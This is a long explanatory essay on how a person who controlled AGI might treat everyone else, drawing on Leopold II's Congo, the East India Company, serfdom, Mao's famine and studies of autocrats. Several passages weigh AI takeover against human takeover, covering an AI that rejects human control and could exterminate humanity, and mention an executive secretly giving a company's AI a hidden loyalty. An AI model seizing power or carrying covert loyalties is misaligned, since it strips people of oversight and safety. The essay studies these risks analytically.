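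The same reader argued that the way the AI framed questions would steer the ruler. An AI that pointed out contradictions in the ruler's views would push the ruler towards a consistent moral theory. Another AI could truthfully tell the ruler that they would feel more fulfilled if they studied Confucianism or Christianity. Herd expects that after long reflection most people would end up close to what he calls libertarian utilitarianism, in which people are free and everyone's welfare counts, though rulers would keep a lot for their own projects. The reader thought this prediction was far too specific.

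Herd replied that nobody's values would have to change, because a ruler who even slightly preferred people's welfare to their suffering could tell the AI to make life better for people and leave the details to it. This reply is easier to defend than the claim that power purifies, but it gives up much of what was new in Herd's argument. It also brings back the weakness in the allocation model. Slight goodwill produces a comfortable world if the ruler's other wants are satiable, but may produce nothing if they are linear or competitive.

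Another reader pointed out that many physically safe people today still worry about what others think of them, so a secure dictator might control culture to protect their reputation. Herd called this a good point, but he thought such worries were much milder than the fear of torture, and that the easiest way to win people's good opinion was to give them what they wanted. A ruler could also have the AI make everyone admire them, which Herd thought need not be very harmful in itself. People who value the freedom to dislike their ruler would disagree. Herd also accepted that cruelty can win status with some audiences.

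#### One ruler, several, or everyone

Herd's prediction applies to a single ruler without rivals, or a small group that cooperates. If several controllers compete, cousin_it expects those who spend least on ordinary people to win. Herd thinks intense competition would be brief, and that even 1 per cent of a rapidly growing economy would make everyone richer than ever. cousin_it replied that competition can use up any amount of resources, so there may never be a surplus to share. Most of their disagreement about material welfare comes from whether competition would leave a surplus. Herd said that without abundance he would also expect leaders to take most of what there was and leave little for everyone else.

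Herd thinks giving everyone powerful AI that obeys them would be riskier still. He compares such AI to a gun that could turn into a nuclear weapon, because its owner could use it to invent new weapons or build better AI. People would need a defence against every kind of attack, and preventing secret development might require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold absolute power anyway. cousin_it replies that defences improve too. One person's AI could cure a virus somebody else made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone.

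Herd's argument is strong against unrestricted access to AI at that level, since a single failure could be fatal, but it gives less support to rule by one person. A reader suggested keeping something like the present arrangement, in which most people can use the best AI but cannot get its help to build a nuclear weapon. The reader also suggested choosing the restrictions more democratically and making the system harder for any one person to seize. Herd says it would be much better if the group in control took direction from the public. He also says he would be undecided between one ruler and wide distribution if he were not worried about misaligned AI, which becomes more likely as more people build AI.

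### Whom the struggle for control selects

Herd's range of 1–10 per cent applies to the people most likely to gain control, who may differ from everyone else. Suppose 1 per cent of people are malevolent, and each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in control. The chance of a malevolent controller is then 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9 per cent. If they are fifty times as likely, it is 34 per cent. The chance stays within Herd's range only if they are no more than about eleven times as likely.

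Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people may be more common among business, military and political leaders than in the general population, because Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power and may be better at getting it. The most dangerous have good self-control and never come to the attention of a psychiatrist or a court, so studies of psychopaths in prison miss them. They can also lie on questionnaires. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that nobody can cheat, perhaps with the help of assessments by former colleagues, and to use these tests on candidates for the most powerful positions.

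Herd accepts that viciousness often helps people gain power, but says that trustworthiness does too, because others support leaders who cooperate. This is truer of some ways of gaining control of AGI than others. An elected president needs broad support before taking office, while an executive who gives the company's AI a hidden loyalty can succeed without it and has to deceive colleagues. Such a plot probably selects for worse people than a race that leaves an ordinary chief executive in the lead.

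Good people might also refuse to take over. Herd expects many of them to overcome their scruples if their AI credibly told them that someone worse would otherwise win. This would weaken selection for malevolence but make seizures of power more common. A reader of *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* doubted that a global dictator would have worse values than the average person, partly because of a low opinion of the average person's values. That may be right about typical dictators, but the danger from sadism depends on the worst ones, so a small increase in their number could matter more than the average dictator's values.

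### Whether a human ruler would be better than an AI

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover of the world would be worse than an AI takeover, though many people assume the opposite. He compares how humans and AI acquire their values. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers reward AI for being helpful and honest, and can watch its behaviour far more closely than society watches a child's. Davidson also considers today's AI nicer than most people.

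However, an AI that seized power would not be typical, since its training would have failed in some way. Davidson thinks the failure might be limited. Developers try to give AI good aims and also to make it accept human control, and they could fail at the second while partly succeeding at the first. A human who seized power would also be unusual, and Davidson expects such a person to be self-obsessed and have dark traits. He thinks AI is less likely than humans to be sadistic or vengeful. Both he and Herd say that a ruler with secure power and plenty of everything would have less reason to mistreat people.

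Davidson calls *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* a rough research note and gives a serious argument against his own view. Developers may train future AI mostly on automated tasks that reward it for getting work done. An AI trained that way might want efficiency and well-organised projects, and could fill the future with things that have little value to people. A reader replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

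Whether a human ruler would be better than a rebellious AI depends mostly on how alien the AI's aims would be. If the AI wiped out humanity, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects, almost any human ruler except a sadist would be better. Davidson expects AI to have aims that humans can recognise. Humans have one clear advantage in distributing the benefits, because most of them like other people and the ordinary pleasures of human life. But some humans are sadists, so human control could produce both better and worse results than AI control for the people living under it.

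### A comfortable world and the best possible one

People live well in Herd's good outcomes, and they live well on the $12,500 in the model. That might be nearly everything most people alive today would ask for. Forethought uses a much more demanding standard, which is whether the future achieves most of the value it could. If value is proportional to the resources devoted to good purposes, a controller who spends 1 per cent on other people and 99 per cent on shrines achieves 1 per cent of the possible value, even if nobody is poor.

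Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers thought a global dictator would have a good chance of getting near the best future, because superintelligent advisers could work out what was right. It gives several reasons for doubt, including that the dictator might not want to know what was right. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Similarly, someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after countless years of moral reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead.

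Dictators who did want to know what is morally right might reach different answers. People now agree on health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement could end once everyone had plenty of them. Two people who concluded that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of mind should have them. If there is a single true morality, it might seem so strange that few people would want to follow it.

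Several people with power could do better than one by trading. Suppose one group wants an ordinary happy society and another wants as many happy beings as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second the distant galaxies, and each would get most of what it wanted. People who cared about digital minds could pay others to treat them well. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* lists the loss of these trades as a disadvantage of dictatorship, and adds that a dictator is unlikely to hold good moral views and act on them. But a group could also demand payment by threatening to create something that others hate, and Forethought warns that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

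Forethought has also modelled how many people should hold power for the future to come close to its best. Most people in the model are content with nearby resources. A few committed altruists want to use the distant galaxies for whatever is truly best, and a few rivals want them for something incompatible. The two groups divide those galaxies in proportion to how many of each hold power, and the value of the future is the share the altruists get. If each group makes up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value is half the chance that at least one member of either group holds power.

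| People who hold power | Expected share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

In this model, increasing the number of rulers from one to 25 makes little difference, but increasing it from 25 to 10,000 makes a very large one. Adding people also raises the chance of including someone who would destroy everything. Based on a guess that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would do so, adding people stops helping at about 10,000. Taking several such models together, Forethought estimates that the best number is between 10,000 and a million, and suspects that considerations outside the models would raise it.

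These numbers depend on guesses about how rare each kind of person is, and on the assumption that the people in power are a random sample of the world's population. A group that seized power together would be much less varied. Twenty-five officials from one administration might hold nearly the same values and be no more willing to challenge one another than a dictator's courtiers.

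## Historical cases of people and companies with unchecked power

Nobody has yet controlled AGI, but some people and companies have ruled others with few restraints. Their conduct is evidence on whether rulers' treatment of people depends more on their character or on whom they have to satisfy. The closest thing to an experiment is a king who ruled two countries at once, since his character was the same in both.

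### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa more than 75 times the size of Belgium. He had to work with ministers and an elected parliament in Belgium, but in the Congo, which he never visited, he had to satisfy only himself and the armed men he hired. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats this contrast as a natural experiment for selectorate theory, which explains rulers' behavior by the number of supporters they need.

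In Belgium, Leopold backed a large road and railway building programme in 1886 to relieve unemployment. In 1889 he supported a law that banned children under twelve from working and limited older children to twelve hours a day. During the same years, his agents in the Congo were forcing people to collect ivory and later rubber, whose price was soaring.

Leopold set rubber quotas and left enforcement to a military force, the Force Publique. Its men earned low wages and large commissions, and no law limited what they could do to villagers who fell short. They beat, maimed and killed people. They also cut off hands to prove how many rebels they had killed, and because the hands brought rewards, they began taking them from people who had not rebelled, including children. One soldier told a Danish missionary, "They kill us if we don't bring the rubber," and said that a commissioner had promised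 to shorten his service if he brought plenty of hands. Leopold also granted large areas to private companies, which extracted rubber through extreme violence and by co-opting local leaders (Lowes and Montero, 2021).

Everyone in the chain had a target and a reward for meeting it, so most of this violence did not require anyone to enjoy it. But the system also let sadists do as they liked. Captain Léon Rom of the Force Publique reportedly decorated the edge of his flower bed with more than twenty human heads.

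The number of deaths is disputed. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate by the historians Adam Hochschild and Jan Vansina that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Other estimates put the fall in population as low as 1.2 million. No reliable census existed at the start of the period, and the 40 years in the higher estimate include 17 when Leopold did not rule the Congo. The fall in population also reflects epidemics, hunger and fewer births, so 10 million is not a count of people killed by Leopold's soldiers. But forced labour made the epidemics, hunger and fall in births worse, which makes his government responsible for far more deaths than its soldiers caused directly.

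In 1908, foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament made Leopold hand the Congo to the Belgian state. The British campaigner Edmund Morel had noticed that great riches were arriving from the Congo while almost nothing but weapons went back, and concluded that Leopold was using slave labour. Missionaries had supplied eyewitness accounts and photographs. Belgian rule was still bad by modern standards, but Bueno de Mesquita considers it a significant improvement on Leopold's.

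The contrast between the two countries suggests that constraints on Leopold mattered more than his character, but the countries differed in other ways too. Belgian ministers and members of parliament shaped the reforms, so Belgium's good laws are weak evidence of what Leopold wanted. Racism may also explain why he treated Africans so much worse than Belgians. Bueno de Mesquita tests this by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965. Mobutu was Congolese, but like Leopold in the Congo, he depended on a small group of supporters and stole so much that people called his government a kleptocracy. Plunder therefore did not require racism. Racism may still have made Leopold's rule deadlier, since Bueno de Mesquita attributes millions of deaths to Leopold and hundreds of thousands to Mobutu.

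The Congo also shows that a ruler's need for people's work does not always keep them safe, because workers have leverage only if they can refuse to work and survive the refusal. Leopold needed Congolese labour because nobody else could collect his rubber, but he got it by terror.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company had many owners and a more orderly government than Leopold's. It was founded in London in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and it held annual elections for its 24 directors. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 troops from its private army defeated as many as 50,000 commanded by the ruler of Bengal, the richest province of India's Mughal Empire.

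Robins (2008), in *This Imperious Company*, calls the East India Company's victory at Plassey more of a business deal than a battle, because the Company had bought the support of leading Bengalis beforehand. These Bengalis thought they were hiring foreign soldiers for a palace coup and could go back to making money afterwards. Instead, the Company put four rulers on the throne in eight years and collected payments each time. Plassey alone brought the Company £2.5 million and its commander, Robert Clive, £234,000, which made him one of the richest men in England at 33.

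In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Robins reports that Clive calculated they would bring in 25 million rupees a year and leave a surplus of 12 million, or about £1.65 million. The Company had previously shipped silver to Bengal to pay for cloth. Now it could use Bengal's taxes instead and, with its competitors gone, pay weavers less. Its dividend rose from 6 per cent in 1765 to 12.5 per cent in 1767.

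Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?*, attributes the famine of 1769–70 to two years of erratic rainfall, made worse by smallpox. The Company's conduct added to the hunger. Its employees hoarded grain as prices rose, and it bought rice for its army while spending little on relief. It raised the land tax by 10 per cent, and so collected more revenue in the famine year, according to Famine Tales' *Chhiattor-er Monnontor*. Paul (2024), in *1930-1943*, finds that the famine had no visible effect on the Company's revenue, and that its collections from 1772 to 1777 were more than double the average under the Mughals.

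People at the time thought that ten million had died, a third of the population of the affected area. Robins gives a modern estimate of about one million. Officials seldom left Calcutta, and they may have counted as dead many people who had moved away. Roy argues that a lack of money and knowledge limited what governments could do about India's nineteenth-century famines. The same may have been true in 1770, but the Company did not need more knowledge to collect less tax.

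The British Parliament took control of the Company slowly:

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1767 | The Company agrees to pay the British government £400,000 a year |
| 1773 | Parliament gains the power to appoint members of Bengal's governing council |
| 1784 | A government board begins to supervise the Company's rule in India |
| 1793 | The government guarantees shareholders a 10% dividend |
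| 1813 | The Company loses its monopoly of trade with India |
| 1833 | The Company loses its monopoly of trade with China |
| 1858 | Parliament removes its last administrative powers after an uprising in India |
| 1874 | The Company pays its final dividend |

Reports of the famine caused outrage in Britain, but Parliament got its chance to intervene when the Company's share price collapsed and it needed a bailout. Some critics also feared for themselves, and a writer in *The Gentleman's Magazine* asked whether the Company would repeat its cruelties in Britain. But the government had been receiving a share of the proceeds since 1767, which gave it a reason to keep the money coming.

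The East India Company gave each shareholder above a certain holding one vote, however many shares they owned. Robins considers this more democratic than the usual modern rule of one vote per share. It protected small shareholders from large ones, but it did not help people in Bengal, who had neither shares nor votes. When the government bought the shareholders out, it paid them £200 for every £100 of stock. An AI company with millions of equal shareholders could treat everyone else just as badly as the Company treated Bengal.

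### Russian landlords and their serfs

An optimist could argue that Leopold and the Company did harm because it was profitable. If people mostly inflict hardship for gain, a controller who already had everything would have little reason to inflict any, which would support Herd's belief that secure power makes rulers kinder. Russian serfdom is a useful test of this argument because it gave tens of thousands of ordinary landowners nearly unlimited power over other people.

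Serfs were peasants whom the law tied to a landlord's estate. In 1858 they made up 43 per cent of the rural population of European Russia. A landlord could buy, sell or lease them and demand almost any amount of rent or unpaid labour.

*The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) compares Russian provinces before and after the tsar freed the serfs in 1861. Serfs made up anywhere from 0.1 per cent of the rural population in Arkhangelsk to 83 per cent in Mogilev. After 1861, provinces with many serfs improved faster, compared with their earlier trends, than provinces with few, as would be expected if serfdom had been holding people back. According to the final results, reported in the American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018), abolition raised Russia's GDP by 17.7 per cent in the second half of the nineteenth century, with increases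 of 16 per cent in agriculture and 37 per cent in industry. Children born into former serf families after emancipation grew 0.78 centimetres taller than they would have under serfdom, a sign that they ate better.

Serfdom held back output because serfs had a reason to work less than they could. Suppose a family grows 100 sacks of grain and gives the landlord 50. One year it works harder and grows 120, so it keeps 70. The landlord now knows how much the family can grow and demands 70 sacks the next year, so the family must keep up the extra work just to keep 50 again. It is better off never revealing that it can grow more. Emancipation fixed the amount that peasants owed, and three-quarters of its effect on farming came within ten years. A later land reform cancelled almost half of the benefit, mainly because many village communes periodically redistributed the land, so families could lose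 fields they had improved.

Greed explains the results better than cruelty does. Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that emancipation increased farm output only where landlords had been unable to commit to fixed demands. Elsewhere, serfs already knew they could keep any extra grain, and emancipation added little to their harvests. Most of the economic damage therefore came from landlords who took as much as they could and whom nobody trusted to stop. But grain yields don't measure beatings or sexual abuse, so they cannot show that cruelty was rare.

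Some serf owners were sadists. Darya Saltykova, a noblewoman, tortured serfs on her estates near Moscow, and officials ignored complaints about her for years. In 1768, Catherine the Great's government imprisoned her for life after finding her guilty of killing 38 people. Russia had roughly 100,000 serf owners by the end of serfdom, so most serfs' lives depended on the character of the average owner, and even Saltykova could hurt only the people on her own estates. If one person controlled AGI, everyone's life would depend on that person's character, and there would be no higher authority to appeal to.

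Russia abolished serfdom because its defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 convinced the government that the country had fallen behind its rivals. Few landlords gave up their power voluntarily. The state compensated them for the land that passed to the peasants, and the former serfs had to repay the state over 49 years.

### The Great Leap Forward

Even a ruler who wants to help people can do enormous harm. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to make China rich quickly by merging farms into huge communes and moving peasants into industry. Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mao wanted to improve the lives of the poor. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, was probably the deadliest in history. Estimates based on official statistics start at about 15 million deaths, while the journalist Yang Jisheng puts the number at 36 million and the historian Frank Dikötter at no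 fewer than 45 million.

Flattery contributed directly to the famine. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and for 1958 they claimed 375 million tonnes of grain when the real figure was about 200 million. The government based its demands on these reports, so it took grain that villages needed to survive. In 1959 it also exported about 4 million tonnes, enough to feed 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

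The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that during China's Great Famine, places that grew more food per person had higher death rates. They attribute this to rigid planning, which could leave more productive regions with less food without anyone intending it. Suppose everyone needs 200 kilograms of grain. The government expects one region to grow 300 kilograms per person and another to grow 220, so it demands 100 from the first and 20 from the second. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected but the demands stay the same, people in the more productive region have 140 kilograms left and people in the other have 156.

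These deaths support the claim that error and flattery kill more people than malice does. Dikötter estimates that officials and militia beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death, about 6 per cent of his total, although officials also starved some people to death by withholding food as a punishment.

Mao was misinformed about the Great Leap Forward, but he also punished people who criticised it. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, sent him a letter criticising the campaign. Mao dismissed Peng and had the party hunt for officials who shared Peng's doubts, after which few dared to report bad news. Deaths from the famine peaked in 1960. Mao probably did not want anyone to starve, but he put his own authority ahead of finding out whether people were starving. A superintelligent adviser could have counted the harvest correctly, but this would have saved people only if Mao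 had been willing to act on the count.

Other leaders helped end the famine. By 1961 the government was importing grain and reducing the power of the communes, and in 1962 Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, blamed the disaster mainly on human error. Mao had learned the truth about the famine by then, but he was no more tolerant of people who told it. He turned on Liu during the Cultural Revolution, and Liu died in custody in 1969.

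### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It also had by far the world's largest economy. It did not use these advantages to conquer anyone, and it gave large sums to other countries, including former enemies.

Moral reluctance was part of the reason. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was more willing to use the monopoly. He wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Truman's government never adopted this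 policy.

The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. An attack might not have defeated the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. Groves thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb, so there seemed to be little hurry. Someone who controlled AGI and a robot army, and whose nearest rival was three months behind, would have more power to attack and much less time to decide whether to do it.

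#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for the United States to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect all countries. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

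The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing inspection. It also refused to give up its veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have opened their territory and stopped their own project while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building a bomb. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

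It is hard to tell how generous the offer was. Few countries have proposed to give up such an important weapon while they alone had it. But the plan would have stopped every rival from building one, and the United States would have kept its advantage until the last stage. Its treatment of Britain suggests it had limited enthusiasm for sharing. British scientists had helped build the bomb, but in August 1946 Congress passed a law that barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country.

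A company or country that led in AI would face the same difficulty if it offered to share control later. Its rivals would have to stop competing first, then trust it to keep its promise when they could no longer force it to.

#### The Marshall Plan

Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, mostly as grants. This was about 5 per cent of one year's American output, or a little over 1 per cent a year. In the allocation model, a donor with an altruism weight of about 1 per cent would give the same amount, but so would a selfish donor who expected to gain more than it gave.

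Altruism had some influence on the Marshall Plan. Many Americans wanted to relieve hunger, and the plan included West Germany only a few years after the war. After the First World War, the victors had demanded reparations from Germany, and after the Second, the Soviet Union was removing factories from its occupation zone.

Strategic interest explains who received Marshall Plan money, and when, better than need does. Communist parties were strong in France and Italy, and American exporters needed European customers. Congress approved the plan in April 1948, weeks after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union could have joined, but it refused and kept Eastern Europe out too. If need had decided who got help, poorer countries would have received more. When India faced a severe food shortage in 1951, Congress spent months debating before it lent the country $190 million for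 grain. The loan came to about 50 cents per Indian, compared with roughly $50 per person in the Marshall Plan countries.

Western Europeans could not have forced the Americans to pay, but they had some leverage because they could have voted for communists or moved closer to the Soviet Union. Whoever controlled AGI without a rival would not need to compete for anyone's loyalty, and might treat everybody the way the United States treated India in 1951, or worse.

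### What carries over to AGI

The rulers in these cases needed people to work or fight for them, had reason to fear losing power, and were mortal. An AGI controller might differ in all three ways, which weakens the pessimistic lessons of history. Leopold wanted rubber, the Company wanted taxes and Russian landlords wanted grain. A controller whose machines produced everything would gain nothing from forcing people to work. A ruler who could not be overthrown would also have less reason than Mao had to treat a critic like Peng as a rival.

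The cruelty of subordinates would also be easier to prevent. Leopold might have struggled to stop every abuse by thousands of armed men far away, even if he had tried. A controller could order intent-aligned AI not to hurt anyone, so abuses would continue only if the controller wanted them or did not care enough to give the order.

The optimistic lessons are just as doubtful, because the same limits helped to end the harm. The Belgian parliament could take the Congo from Leopold, and the British government could refuse the Company money. Foreign armies frightened the tsar into reform. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, his successors were letting families farm for themselves again. A controller with a secure lead over the whole world would face no parliament, creditor or foreign army. If AI also prevented ageing, or kept enforcing a dead ruler's policies, a mistake as bad as the Great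 Leap Forward could continue indefinitely. American restraint after 1945 is no more reassuring, since the country had elections, few bombs and a powerful rival.

In one respect, the removal of the Cherokee from the south-eastern United States in the 1830s is a closer parallel to AGI than any of these cases. Settlers wanted Cherokee land but had little use for Cherokee labour, so that labour gave the Cherokee no protection. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over the Cherokee, but nobody enforced the ruling, and Georgia and President Andrew Jackson pressed on with the removal. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 people to move west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

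An economy run by AGI could also need land for power stations and data centres. The comparison with the Cherokee is limited, because thousands of settlers were competing for Cherokee farms, while a single controller with no rivals could build elsewhere and leave people where they lived. Building elsewhere would cost very little compared with the economy's output, but a controller with unlimited wants might still take the land.

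## Cross-country studies of rulers, favouritism and resource wealth

Leopold II and Mao are well known because they did so much harm, which makes them a poor guide to the typical ruler with few restraints. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying hundreds of rulers, asking how much a ruler changes a country's fortunes and which citizens gain.

### When a ruler dies in office

Growth often changes when a country's leader does, but the leader may not be the cause. A slump can bring down a government, and the economy may then recover whoever takes over. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which a bad economy might provoke. This left 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000, and they compared growth in the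 five years before and the five years after each one.

If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around these deaths than at other times. In fact the variance of the changes was 31 per cent higher than normal. Call the ratio of the two variances J, so that J is 1.31. Annual growth in these countries has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about

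6 × √((J − 1) ÷ 5)

percentage points to growth each year, where 5 is the number of years on each side of the death. The result is about 1.5 points for all leaders. For autocrats J is 1.62, which gives 2.1 points, while Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. An extra 2.1 points a year would make a country about half as rich again after 20 years as it would have been under an average autocrat. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature.

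The deaths did not raise or lower growth on average, because some successors did better and others did worse. Growth also did not pick up more after the death of a leader who had ruled for longer, as we would expect if power steadily corrupted rulers. This finding doesn't support Seth Herd's belief that secure power improves rulers either. But none of these rulers was as secure as the controller Herd has in mind, and growth is a poor measure of kindness.

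Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, point out two weaknesses in the evidence from leaders' deaths. Fifty-seven deaths is a small sample, and a sudden death can disrupt an economy even if the old and new leaders are equally good. Their own test uses all leaders with growth data from 1876 to 2010. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping each leader's time in office the same length. If leaders matter, growth should match the real terms of office more closely than the shuffled ones, and it did in all but three of the shuffles.

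The new method gave almost the same answer as the old one. Berry and Fowler attribute about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries to leaders, and a leader one standard deviation above average again adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth. The figure is about 2 points in countries that were always autocracies, though there were only 29 of these and the result is borderline. They found little evidence of any effect in countries that were always democracies. Their test could be biased if growth determined how long leaders stayed in office, but their simulations suggest that the bias is small. They also found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance, perhaps because boards and competitors restrain them.

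Leaders seem to matter less in democracies. This may be because parliaments and courts stop them from doing much good or harm, or because elections pick people of similar quality. If the first explanation is right, an elected leader who used AI to escape all restraint could turn out as good or as bad as any autocrat. If the second is right, voters would already have kept out some of the worst candidates.

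Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, studied 339 hereditary monarchs in 13 European states. Centuries of marriage between relatives had made some monarchs much less able than others. Carlos II of Spain, for example, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to separate the effect of a ruler's ability from that of good or bad times. A ruler one standard deviation more able than average enlarged the state's territory by 16 per cent and its urban population by 14 per cent. Ability made almost no difference where a parliament limited the monarch's power.

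This extends the pattern back to the Middle Ages, but it relies on ability scores that a historian assigned in the early twentieth century, and on the assumption that inbreeding harmed states only by producing worse rulers. The scores also measure ability rather than goodwill, so a clever king who conquered his neighbours would score well however he treated the people he conquered.

Even if rulers matter, it is very hard to tell which ones are good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the effects of 650 individual leaders on growth and could distinguish only about 45 of those effects from zero. Autocrats were not over-represented among the 45, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that the ruler's contribution is hard to separate from luck. If growth under a leader is 6 percentage points above normal, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is only about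 1 point. A prosperous decade under someone seeking to control AGI would therefore be weak evidence that they could be trusted with it.

### Whom rulers favour

Growth figures also don't show who receives the money. Mobutu built a $100 million palace complex in his remote home town in the Congo, with an airport that could take Concorde. In *Regional Favoritism*, Hodler and Raschky (2014) studied how common such favouritism is. They used satellite images of lights at night, which are a good guide to economic activity in places without reliable statistics. They covered 38,427 regions in 126 countries from 1992 to 2009, and compared each region's brightness when someone born there was in power with its brightness at other times.

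On average, a leader's home region was about 4 per cent brighter and 1 per cent richer while the leader was in office. In countries with weak political institutions, it was about 30 per cent brighter and 9 per cent richer. The gains grew faster after a leader had been in power for about 12 years, longer than most democracies allow, and they did not last after the leader left office. *Regional Favoritism* (Düben, Hodler and Raschky, 2026) has since reported the same pattern, using new satellite data and many more countries.

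Night-time lights can show where a government spends money, but not why or who in the region benefits. For example, a new palace and airport would make a town brighter even if its people were no better off. However, Hodler and Raschky found that a considerable part of the benefit reached fairly large areas, and so presumably many people.

#### Roads in Kenya

Kenya allows a closer look at road spending because it moved out of democracy and back, and the sitting president stayed in office each time. Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, became an autocrat when opposition parties disappeared in 1969. Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, took over the autocracy in 1978 and had to accept multiparty politics in 1992. In *The Value of Democracy*, Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues (2015) collected data on road spending in all 41 districts from 1963 to 2011. Each district had a dominant ethnic group, so they could compare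 spending per person in districts dominated by the president's group with the national average.

| President | Period | Regime | Road spending per person on the president's group, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyatta | 1963–69 | Democracy | About 1 |
| Kenyatta | 1970–78 | Autocracy | About 2 |
| Moi | 1979–92 | Autocracy | 2.68 |
| Moi | 1993–2002 | Democracy | 1.62 |
| Kibaki | 2003–11 | Democracy | 1.00 |

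Kenyatta and Moi each changed how much they favoured their own districts when the regime changed during his presidency, and the change was large. Burgess and colleagues worked out where Kenya would have built roads to connect the largest and closest markets. The presidents' districts would have had no advantage, so they were not favoured simply because they were better places for roads. About 70 per cent of Kenyans belonged to groups that never produced a president, and their districts received less than the average in every year of autocracy.

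Publicity seems to have contributed to this restraint. The number of stories about roads in one leading newspaper roughly doubled after 1992, and parliament and campaign groups became more active. But democracy did not reduce favouritism in cabinet posts. The president's group held a share of these posts about 65 per cent larger than its share of the population.

The study covers only one country and one kind of spending, and its finding that favouritism disappeared under democracy is uncertain. In its preferred estimate, the president's districts still received more than other districts in democratic periods, by about 40 per cent of the national average. The margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be zero or much larger.

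Worldwide evidence on ethnic groups is less encouraging about democracy. *Ethnic Favoritism* (De Luca, Hodler and colleagues, 2018) used night lights in about 140 countries and found that leaders' ethnic homelands became 7–10 per cent brighter. The effect was about as strong outside Africa as within it, and better political institutions did not significantly reduce it. Elections seem to be part of the reason, because leaders who need votes may seek them from their own ethnic group. De Luca and colleagues think affection for the group probably matters too.

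Favouritism of this kind is not always unjust. When Evo Morales became Bolivia's first indigenous president, his government spent heavily on literacy, health and electricity in the poor highlands where many indigenous people lived. The spending helped his own group, but it also reduced poverty.

Someone who controlled AGI and needed no votes would have no electoral reason to favour anyone, but might still favour the people they felt affection for. They could therefore be sincerely generous and still leave out most of the world.

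### Income that needs few workers

Oil is the closest thing today to income that a ruler can collect without most people's work. The resource curse, after which Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse, may harm democracy as well as public welfare. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he controlled for income and location in the Middle East. He suggested that oil let governments keep taxes low and buy support, pay for larger security forces, and put off the social changes that usually accompany rising incomes.

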